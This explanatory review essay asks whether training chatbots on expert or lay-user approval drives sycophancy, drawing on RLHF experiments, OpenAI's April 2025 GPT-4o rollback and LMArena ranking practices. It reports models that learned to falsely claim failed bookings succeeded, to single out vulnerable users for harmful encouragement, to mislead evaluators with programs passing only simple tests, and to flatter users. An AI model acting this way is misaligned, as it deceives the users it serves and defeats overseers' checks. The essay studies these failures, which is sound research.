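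| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | - | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, a 28% increase is only about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 19%. If the helpfulness scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the version trained without hearts to the one trained most strongly on hearts about 56% of the time.

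The goodbyes arose because people tend to give a heart as they finish a conversation, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. *CharacterFlywheel* found a similar pattern with thumbs-up. The version with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye even when users weren't leaving. When one user typed gibberish, it repeatedly wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Higher approval can therefore come with lower engagement, because a chatbot that keeps ending conversations may receive more hearts but lose users.

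Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts from users only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. A goodbye would then earn a reward only where hired raters would find it reasonable. This would give the raters a veto over users' approval, even though the team argues against relying on hired raters.

In the experiment, replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, without becoming longer. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where validation can be harmful. The experiment didn't measure sycophancy, and the team doesn't report whether the model took users' side more often.

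Hearts also represent users imperfectly, because they come only from people who chose to react, and only when they felt like it. The houseplant seller might be grateful for answer B a month later, but if they gave it no heart at the time, it would count as a failure in the training data.

### Simulated users open to manipulation

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) earlier studied approval rewards that would be too risky to try on real people, so language models played the users and gave the feedback. The chat model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, learned from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over repeated rounds of conversation and training.

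The researchers built four settings in which a harmful reply could earn a better rating than a good one. In one, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it. At first, the chat model's behavior was almost entirely acceptable in most settings, but within a few rounds it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. It also learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, leave out the risks of a harmful choice, and agree with extreme political opinions.

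In a further test, most of the simulated users seeking therapy-like support rewarded good advice, and a few rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when those few were 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else.

This result shows a weakness in averaging that the earlier houseplant example doesn't capture. When everyone receives the same answer, feedback from 98 sensible users outweighs feedback from two vulnerable ones. But if the prompt shows what kind of person is asking, a policy can give each group the answer it rewards, and the majority's feedback no longer protects the minority. The amplification theorem applies to one prompt at a time, so it allows the same outcome.

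Hired raters, expert or not, have an advantage here because the chat model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues note that this advantage weakens when raters hold the conversations themselves, because their messages reveal something about them.

The researchers tried two remedies, with mixed results. They first added ordinary human preference data, including HH-RLHF, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although the model did better on safety tests. They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. That often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying about the booking to talking users out of making one, a tactic the AI judge often missed. A travel agent might have noticed it,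 but the experiment didn't include human reviewers.

Training often had no effect on the models' scores on two standard sycophancy benchmarks, and the scores didn't change at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable. A developer who compared expert and user rewards on those benchmarks alone could wrongly conclude that the choice didn't matter.

The simulated users limit what the study shows about real ones. The researchers designed the vulnerable users to reward bad advice, and they concede that one of the four settings is unrealistic. Similar behaviour did emerge in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. When Han and colleagues later tested on real users, the problem was much milder: needless goodbyes. But a rate averaged over a million prompts could easily hide behaviour aimed at a few people.

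### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

Training on hired raters' judgments can also produce answers that persuade without being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to check answers a model gave before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

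The evaluators had some relevant skill. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers through Upwork for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For the programming task, they recruited ten computer science and electronic engineering students who knew Python. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments. They had only three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which take about 15 minutes to read at a normal speed.

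The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one that had learned from votes in Chatbot Arena and one that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments. Evaluators' approval rose by 9.4 percentage points with the first and 6.0 with the second, while correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the Chatbot Arena reward and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the other.

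On the programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points and the share of wrong programs that evaluators approved rose by 18.3 points. A pilot study had found that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. The evaluators' training in programming didn't protect them, because the reward was based on how they checked programs.

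Later work casts serious doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each passage to 482 tokens before giving it to the model. GPT-4o classed 86-88% of the questions as unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they could reward a convincing argument but couldn't check it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter for about 98% of questions.

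Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment that used general human preferences, but gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training (guessing would score 50%), and the sign of reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it probably doesn't explain all of the original result.

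According to the critics, the original researchers defended the limited information as part of a realistic test of human evaluation. The critics reply that the paper never mentioned that the information was limited. They also found that the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't rerun that task or repeat the human evaluations. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but object that the study gives little evidence of how strong that incentive is in ordinary training. Carroll also helped lead the study of simulated users, so he isn't generally sceptical of the problem.

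In the corrected experiment, a reward based on general preferences led to more accurate answers once the reward model had the text to check them against. Where the relevant facts are available in writing, giving them to the reward model may improve accuracy more than replacing lay raters with experts. The houseplant seller's prompt, for example, already contains the cost and the price. But advice about an illness or a legal dispute often depends on facts that only a specialist would think to look for.

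### A reward model trained on professionals' edits

Where these experiments use expert judgment, it is mostly in reward models, the stage before a policy is trained. For example, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) trained new reward models for creative writing on corrections by professional writers. Existing reward models are often barely better than chance at recognising which creative writing trained annotators prefer.

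Their data were 1,282 AI-written paragraphs, each with a version that a professional had edited. They treated the edited version as the better one and also used quality scores from 1 to 10 for the paragraphs before and after editing. An edited pair is more informative than two separate answers because its two versions differ mainly where the professional saw something to fix, such as a cliché or an unnecessary explanation.

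The best of the new reward models chose the preferred text in 74% of the 4,729 comparisons in a benchmark assembled from five datasets. Leading chat models scored close to chance on the same comparisons. Four of the datasets came from experts and one from crowd votes, so the 74% measures agreement with both groups.

The researchers then had a model produce several revisions of a draft and used the reward model to rank them. Nine experienced writers compared the results and agreed with the reward model 66% of the time, or 72.2% when its scores differed by more than 1 point. That may be close to how often two writers agree with each other. In the imitation study by Chakrabarty and Dhillon, a kappa of 0.41 implied that two trained writers would choose the same text about 70% of the time, although they were judging different material.

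This is good evidence that a reward model can learn part of what professionals value. It is weaker evidence of what a policy would learn from that reward. Reinforcement learning optimises harder than choosing the best of a few revisions, so it could find weaknesses that the revisions wouldn't expose. The less-favoured training text was always unedited AI prose, so the reward model may have learned to recognise signs of human editing as well as quality. A policy could exploit that by imitating those signs, much as the most heart-driven chatbot imitated farewells.

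The edits also concerned style, so the experiment provides little evidence about flattery. A copy-editor could make answer A much better written without mentioning the $3 loss. To teach a reward model about sycophancy with the same method, an accountant would have to create the training pairs by editing the advice itself, adding the missing calculation and changing little else.

### Rubrics with a preference for agreement

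When experts write criteria for an AI judge instead of rating answers themselves, any preference for agreement in the criteria affects every score. In part of their sycophancy study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of a rubric that describes a desirable quality in terms of agreement.

They started with 3,602 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, derived from real conversations with AI. They selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote two rubrics for each, one that emphasised the value and one that favoured its opposite. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the criteria encouraged it. The rubric for social harmony, for example, rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

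The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, on each rubric. For every prompt, the model wrote several answers and the judge scored them. Training then favoured answers according to how far they stood above the group's average:

advantage = (answer's score - group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a small preference. If two answers score 7.0 and 7.1, their advantages are -1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 2 and 9. So when two answers are otherwise equally good, a judge's slight preference for agreement can decide which one training favours.

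After 1,000 training steps, models trained on rubrics that emphasised a value agreed inappropriately with 39.88% of test messages, compared with 36.93% for models trained on rubrics that opposed it. The gap grew steadily, from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. Emphasising the value led to more inappropriate agreement than opposing it for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. A model trained with a neutral judge scored 37.89%, so about two-thirds of the average gap came from emphasising the values and the rest from opposing them.

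The effect is more impressive for its consistency than its size. The researchers chose values they expected to cause trouble, and when they tried 20 random values, some rubrics increased sycophancy and others reduced it. They also used only one small model. The experiment shows that a rubric can introduce sycophancy without anyone asking for it, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

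An AI wrote these rubrics, so the result isn't evidence against experts' criteria, but experts could make the same mistake. If a developer asked counsellors only to define a supportive answer, the counsellors might reasonably include validating the person's feelings, and a judge might apply that criterion to the person's account of events too. The developer could reduce this risk by also asking for criteria on when an answer should question the account.

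### Rewards with visible weights

An ordinary reward model gives a single score, so a developer can't easily tell whether it rewards agreement. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built one that lets developers see this. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, and used 89 of them in their experiments. An AI judge scored answers on each criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores.

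To set the initial weights, the researchers asked three models to rank answers using the constitution, then found the weights that best reproduced each model's rankings. Although the constitution discourages sycophancy, the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3, so the fitted reward favoured sycophantic answers. The weight was close to zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. The same constitution therefore led to different incentives depending on which model applied it.

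To score sycophancy, the judge compared an answer with new answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion. For the houseplant seller, the new prompt would give the same costs and price without suggesting that the plan is good. If the model then warned about the loss, its original praise probably depended on what the seller wanted to hear. Praise for a profitable plan wouldn't count as sycophancy if the model gave it both times.

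Gaebler and colleagues then trained the models on the answers that scored highest under different weights. They asked each model to rate the same text on a five-point scale, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Making the weight on sycophancy more negative substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The effect also appeared on written arguments, although the training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained, partly because the judge's scores were imprecise.

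In a separate version, the researchers required every desirable behaviour to have a weight of zero or more and every undesirable one a weight of zero or less. Rankings could then determine how much sycophancy lowered the reward, but could never make it raise the reward. Training with this version gave similar results. The safeguard depends on someone listing the behaviour and deciding whether it is good or bad. Experts could make that judgment once instead of in every rating.

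The method has three limitations. A policy may exploit a behaviour that the rubric omits. Choosing from a fixed set of answers also tests the reward less severely than letting the policy search for new ones. Finally, if the model overlooks the $3 loss whether or not the seller expresses an opinion, the comparison shows no sycophancy even though the answer is bad.

Researchers could use the same method to compare raters by fitting one set of weights to accountants' rankings and another to lay people's rankings of the same answers. They could then see how much each group favoured sycophancy after accounting for accuracy, clarity and tone. This would cost much less than training a policy for each group. But if the judge missed the same errors as the lay raters, the weights would mislead researchers about why the groups disagreed.

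### Sycophancy that comes before preference training

Even perfect ratings might leave much of a model's sycophancy in place, because some of it develops before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* compared three families of open models before and after preference training on three kinds of sycophancy test, for nine comparisons in all. Before preference training, the models had already learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers, and their sycophancy scores were at least 92% of their later scores. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

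Later training without human ratings could have a larger effect. In a test of how often models took the user's side on political, philosophical and research questions, OLMo 3 did so 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after a further stage that rewarded answers a program could check. A developer would be wrong to blame the raters for that increase.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that two kinds of sycophancy have different origins. The researchers tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. In one condition, someone suggested a wrong answer before the model replied. These suggestions influenced every model even before it had learned to act as an assistant, and a professor's opinion counted for more than an unreliable person's. In the other condition, the user objected after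 the model had answered. Models at the earliest stage mostly kept their answers, while every later version gave in more often.

The later versions included some that had learned only from example answers, so ratings can't be the only reason models give in to suggestions. Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. A suggestion changes the answer only if its influence exceeds the initial lead of the model's own choice. If training doubles that lead, answers will change less often even if suggestions have just as much influence.

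These findings limit how much a developer can expect from changing the raters, but raters still matter. Preference training changed these models little with the datasets their developers chose. Williams and colleagues changed models much more in a few rounds, using a reward that strongly favoured harmful answers. Preference data that favoured justified correction might also undo some of what a model had learned earlier.

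### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have trained one copy of a model on experts' choices and another on lay people's choices between the same answers, then compared the two copies' sycophancy, although a brief literature search could have missed one. The closest experiments differ from this design. The HelpSteer3 reward models were trained on judgments from different groups of raters, but those groups judged different prompts. Han and colleagues increased the weight on users' approval without removing the annotators. The hindsight experiment changed when raters gave their judgments without changing who the raters were.

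*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses a simplified design in which a number controls how easily a simulated evaluator is swayed. A model checks users' answers to one-digit sums and earns extra reward for agreeing with them. During training, the model sees a label showing how suggestible the evaluator is. The researchers then set the label to zero, lower than any level used in training, to test whether the model stops accepting wrong sums. Nobody knows in advance how easily human raters are swayed, so researchers making a direct comparison have to infer it from the models' behaviour.

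Such an experiment could use several thousand requests for advice on subjects where the facts are known. Half would contain a plan or belief that deserves support and half one that needs correction. Each would come with an agreeing answer and a challenging one, with polish varied separately so that raters couldn't use it as a guide. Four groups would choose between the same pairs with the same instructions, time and pay:

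| Who chooses | What the comparison with lay raters would test |
|---|---|
| Lay raters judging strangers' requests | Baseline |
| Lay raters who also receive a short summary of the facts | Whether missing information explains their choices |
| Domain experts judging strangers' requests | Whether expertise adds anything beyond the facts |
| The people who wrote the requests | Whether a personal stake increases the preference for agreement |

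The researchers would train a reward model on each group's choices, then train a policy against each reward model, all from the same starting point. They would also have to equalise the optimisation pressure. If experts prefer one answer of a pair 80% of the time and lay raters prefer one 60% of the time, the fitted score gaps between the two answers are about 1.39 and 0.41. With identical settings, the experts' reward would push the policy more than three times as hard because the experts were more consistent. Comparing policies that have drifted equally far from the starting model would reduce this problem.

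The final test should measure whether the model supports sound plans as well as whether it corrects bad ones. It should include suggestions users make before the model answers and objections they raise afterwards. It should also vary what the prompt reveals about the user, to detect behaviour aimed at particular people. Where a plan's results are known, the researchers could also compare the advice with them.

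The researchers would need about 4,000 test prompts for each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point difference, such as 38% against 35%. Using the same prompts for every policy would reduce that number. The researchers would also need to repeat the training several times, because two policies trained on the same ratings can differ by chance.

If the policy trained on experts' ratings were less sycophantic than the one trained on informed lay raters' ratings, a developer would have a reason to pay for expertise. If the two policies behaved alike, giving lay raters a summary of the facts would be better value. If the experts' ratings produced a better reward model but no better policy, the problem would lie in how training used the ratings, and hiring more experts wouldn't solve it.

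## Approval signals and expert warnings in deployed systems

Companies choose their training signals without waiting for a controlled comparison of raters. Some have described what happened when user approval and expert judgment conflicted in a live product. One of the most detailed accounts is about GPT-4o, ChatGPT's flagship model in the spring of 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained and tested its April update. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's document on how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial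 when OpenAI tested it separately.

OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small weight on approval can have a large effect of this kind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary reward scores the honest answer to the houseplant seller 0.5 above the flattering one, while a thumbs reward scores it 1.0 below. With the optimisation pressure from the earlier worked example, the results would be:

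| Weight on primary reward | Weight on thumbs | Honest answer's net lead | How often the trained policy gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | +0.50 | 92% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.20 | 73% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | -0.10 | 38% |

At a weight of 0.2, the honest answer still earns the higher reward, but flattery rises from 8% of answers to 27%. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that the thumbs reward was too easy to over-optimise, because reinforcement learning with several rewards tends to optimise the simplest one.

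OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update changed several things at once, and the company hasn't published a comparison with and without the thumbs reward. Meta's live tests of heart reactions are better evidence of what such a reward does, because they varied only the weight on approval. OpenAI also doesn't say where its primary signal came from. It could have depended on trained annotators, domain experts or a model applying the Model Spec, so the episode doesn't show that expert ratings had been restraining sycophancy.

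Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions by measures such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The small number of users who received the update seemed to like it. However, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of that impression alone, and chose to launch because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

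OpenAI's rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected users' reports that the model had praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" and endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

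Users' approval had supported the launch, but within days users helped expose the fault by describing particular answers. The abuse survivors had likewise revealed more in their comments than in their ratings.

### What the testers noticed

OpenAI's expert testers are model designers, not domain experts. They spend time talking to each new model before launch, which the company calls a "vibe check". They judge the whole model over many conversations instead of choosing the better of two answers, so their warning is only indirect evidence about expert preference ratings.

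OpenAI's description of the warning is ambiguous. It says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, as some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. This could mean that nobody asked the testers to look for sycophancy, or that they looked and didn't report it. Georgetown Law interprets the passage, together with the lack of automated checks, as an admission that OpenAI hadn't tested for sycophancy. On either reading, OpenAI's account is a reason to take a vague expert warning seriously, but it doesn't show that experts identified the fault.

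*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries, describes a more specific warning. In the version Khaleej Times published, four employees said users preferred the update, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. A member of the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH felt off. According to the article, the model was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

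If this account is right, at least some of the experts recognised the problem. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, but only a few of them gave details of the warning. Both accounts also date from after the public backlash, when employees knew what had gone wrong and could easily remember a vague unease as a clear diagnosis. OpenAI had a reason to describe the warning as vague, because overruling a vague warning looks more forgivable. Messages written before the launch would settle how clear the warning was, but neither account quotes any.

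The company's motive is also disputed. The Decoder, summarising the Times report, says management approved the release to prioritise engagement. Lambert thinks the cause was a mistake in training and evaluation. He says people who train model behaviour at leading laboratories told him user retention wasn't a concern. The two explanations are compatible, because a team that never set out to increase return visits could still have taken an increase as a sign that the model was more useful.

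### The value of a vague warning

Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, nearly all of them favourable. He argues that researchers are likely to discount a gut feeling because they are trained to improve what they can measure. He also suggests that the update may have been a better assistant for most tasks and failed only in personal reflection and debate. If so, users in the A/B test had some reason to prefer it, but averaging their ratings hid a failure in a minority of conversations.

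A warning should count for less the more often testers give one when nothing is wrong. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones. If they report unease about an update, the chance that it has a serious fault rises from 5% to 17%. That would justify delaying the launch for a few days to find out what is bothering them, though perhaps not cancelling it. If the testers were uneasy about half of all sound updates, their warning would raise the chance only to 8%.

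One correct warning isn't enough to establish how reliable OpenAI's testers are. OpenAI doesn't report how often they had doubts about updates that turned out well. The April warning became well known because the launch failed, but a warning that needlessly delayed a good model would probably never become public.

OpenAI could also have measured the problem the experts warned about. It was already researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but hadn't made that work part of its release process. Testing both models on a few hundred prompts in which users proposed good and bad plans would have shown whether the new model praised bad plans more often than the old one. The experts' warning would then have helped the company decide what to test, even if they were wrong about the cause.

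### OpenAI's changes and its later practice

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality and behaviour problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches over qualitative warnings even when A/B tests look good. These commitments would give expert testers something close to a veto. OpenAI also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release, which would give it fuller comments from users.

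OpenAI also planned to change the approval signal itself. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This resembles the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues tested, although satisfaction after a month of use isn't the same as satisfaction after learning whether the advice worked.

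Little public evidence shows how OpenAI carried out these plans. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged independent verification. The Decoder reports that OpenAI later added stricter safeguards to GPT-5, but also brought back a warmer tone and customisable personalities in October 2025.

User preferences seem to have remained important. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a "code red" memo calling for work on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a blog post by ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the memo also referred to user signals. People involved in training told the Journal that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to these signals,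 which came from comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. They called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

This evidence is second-hand, and it doesn't show how much weight users' votes had in training later models or what checks limited their influence. It does suggest that OpenAI kept using approval as a signal after the April episode. This can be reasonable, since a thumbs-down often identifies a real failure, but protection against pleasing but shallow answers then depends on the other rewards and on whether anyone acts on the testers' warnings.

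### Thumbs-up ratings at Anthropic

Anthropic has studied what its own users approve of. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude, all from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could weaken a person's own judgment:

- **Reality distortion:** the model confirms a doubtful belief, such as a user's theory that colleagues are spying on them.
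- **Value-judgment distortion:** the user hands a moral judgment to the model, for example by asking whether their partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over a personal decision, for example by sending a break-up message that the model wrote.

The researchers classify these as kinds of "disempowerment potential" because they can rarely tell from a conversation whether any harm followed. The categories only partly overlap with sycophancy. Flattering validation was the most common route to reality distortion, but a model that writes a break-up message on request may not be flattering the user.

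A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as requests for help with code. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining conversations, about 110,000, from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. It rated about one conversation in 1,300 as severe for reality distortion, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. The rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion.

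To check the ratings, the researchers had one person label 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is reasonable accuracy for comparing groups of conversations, but not for counting rare ones. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for reality distortion, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the conversations it rated severe. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

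The analysis of approval used a different sample of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a thumbs-up more often. A reward model trained on these ratings could therefore favour answers that confirm doubtful beliefs or make personal decisions for users.

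Part of the difference may come from timing, because the comparison pools all the months. The monthly thumbs-up rate rose from about 73-76% in late 2024 to about 84% in late 2025, and flagged conversations also became more common over that period. If flagged conversations had been three times as common from May 2025 onwards, for example, their thumbs-up rate would be about 1.4 points above the overall rate even if users were indifferent to the distortion. Comparing conversations from the same month would remove this problem.

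Rating conversations was voluntary, and Anthropic notes that the people who did so may not represent its users. The researchers also didn't know how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Someone going through a break-up might give a thumbs-up because the reply had a kind tone, and would have done the same if it had also included doubts about their account. The pattern held across subjects, so it isn't simply a result of people rating personal conversations higher than technical ones.

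The researchers also report that in months when mental health made up a larger share of the rated interactions, more of those interactions were flagged, which could suggest users like these conversations. The correlation was 0.92, compared with -0.92 for software development. But the data cover only about 14 months, and any two quantities that both rise over a year will be strongly correlated. The researchers also point out that the positive correlation could appear even if users disliked the distortion in every subject but disliked it less in some.

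### Ratings after users had acted

Some rated conversations showed signs that the distortion had actually happened. Users who had acted on the model's guidance, or adopted its moral judgments, against their own values gave a thumbs-up much less often than average. Some had sent messages the model wrote and then told it "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

This resembles the result of the hindsight experiment, in which shoppers lowered their ratings after finding out what they had bought, but much of the drop here comes from how the study defined distorted action. A conversation counted only if the user expressed regret and connected it to the model's influence. Someone who sent a message written by the model and was delighted with the result wouldn't count. The finding shows that people who regret following the model's guidance rate it poorly, not that acting on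 an answer generally makes people like it less.

The evidence on value judgments is even weaker. The researchers found no genuine examples to test their classifier on while developing it to detect cases in which users had adopted the model's values. They also found none in the sample of 1.5 million conversations.

Reality distortion followed the opposite pattern. Users who had adopted a false belief, and in some cases had ended relationships or confronted people because of it, still gave a thumbs-up more often than average. They were grateful because they thought the model had helped them see the truth. Later feedback would correct the reward only if the user discovered the mistake. This is a problem for OpenAI's plan to rely on long-term satisfaction, because a person can stay satisfied with a false belief for years.

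An outside expert reading the conversation, such as a psychiatrist, might do better here because they wouldn't share the user's conviction. The study didn't test this. It used Claude Opus's judgments as its standard, based on definitions the researchers had written.

### What a trained preference model favoured

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model (they call it a preference model) of the kind used to train Claude. They had Claude Opus 4.5 invent 3,600 conversations in which a user invited an AI model to confirm a belief, pass a moral judgment or make a decision. They kept the 360 most likely to produce a distorting answer, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best answer from larger and larger sets of them.

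The share of distorting answers barely changed. Because the test used deliberately difficult prompts, it doesn't show how often the problem would arise in ordinary use. The reward model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it favoured distorting answers less than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had. But it still failed to remove distorting answers when better ones were available. The researchers don't report whose judgments trained the reward model, so the result can't be attributed to either experts or lay raters.

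Some of the labels are also debatable. In one example, a tired and hungry user with a report due asked the model to "just decide for me". One answer told them to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. The other gave similar advice but handed the decision back to the user. The grader classed the first answer as distorting, and the reward model scored it 0.98 higher than the second. If these scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, that gap means raters would choose the first answer about 73% of the time.

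Many experts might choose that answer too. A clear instruction may better serve someone who is too hungry to think straight, and nothing in the answer is false. The researchers acknowledge that their grader sometimes distinguished between two answers with identical advice only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A model trained with that grader as its reward could learn to add the phrase without giving better advice.

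### Public votes on LMArena

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, publicly ranks models by users' votes. According to *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a user writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the more helpful one, and these votes determine each model's score. Hiding the names stops voters from favouring a brand. But voters are judging answers to their own prompts, and in the earlier analysis they strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims.

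A developer can adapt a model to these voters without training on their votes. In April 2025, Meta advertised Llama 4 with the Arena score of an experimental version tuned for conversation, but released a different version to the public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. A few companies could test several variants this way and disclose only the scores they liked.

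When a developer picks the highest-scoring of 27 model variants, that score is inflated even if the variants are equally good. If chance typically shifts each score by 10 points, the highest of the 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes. If the variants do differ, this selection favours whatever voters like, including warmth and agreement. This is like using a reward model to pick the best of 27 answers, except that public votes replace the reward model and the developer picks a whole model instead of a single answer.

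The same paper estimates that even limited extra data from the site can raise a model's score on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, by up to 112% in relative terms. The researchers conclude that developers are fitting their models to the Arena instead of improving them in general. Lambert notes that Cohere Labs led the study and that LMArena responded to it several times. Cohere sells its own language models, so it has an interest in how its competitors are ranked. Data vendors have a similar conflict. Scale AI sells human ratings and runs a private leaderboard, so it stands to gain if developers lose confidence in public votes. These interests don't make the criticisms wrong, but they are reasons to prefer claims that outsiders can check against the voting data.

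LMArena corrects its rankings for style by adding measured features, such as length and formatting, to the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one writes longer ones and wins 60% of the votes. An uncorrected ranking would put that model 0.41 ahead in log-odds. If voters across the whole site favour longer answers by the same margin, the correction attributes the lead to length and ranks the models equally.

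Such a correction can penalise long answers that win because they include a necessary warning, since the formula can't easily separate that benefit from padding. It also doesn't adjust for features that nobody has measured, so a short, plainly formatted answer that tells the houseplant seller the plan is brilliant would lose nothing. Adding a term for agreement would require the same labels as the bias models described earlier, and would also penalise warranted agreement. The correction changes only the published ranking, so a developer who trains on the raw votes still gets the original bias.

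LMArena also ranks models on expert-level prompts alone. This ranking doesn't necessarily show what experts prefer, because LMArena selects the votes by prompt rather than by the voter's qualifications, though people who write such prompts probably know more about the subject than the average voter. If a model drops from first place overall to fifth on these prompts, it may be worse at hard problems, or voters may be less interested in praise when they ask about a proof than about a quarrel. To isolate the effect of expertise, LMArena would need randomly assigned judges to vote on the same answers, as in the experiment proposed earlier. The ranking is also less certain because it uses fewer votes. If one vote in 20 qualifies, the margins of error are about 4.5 times as wide.
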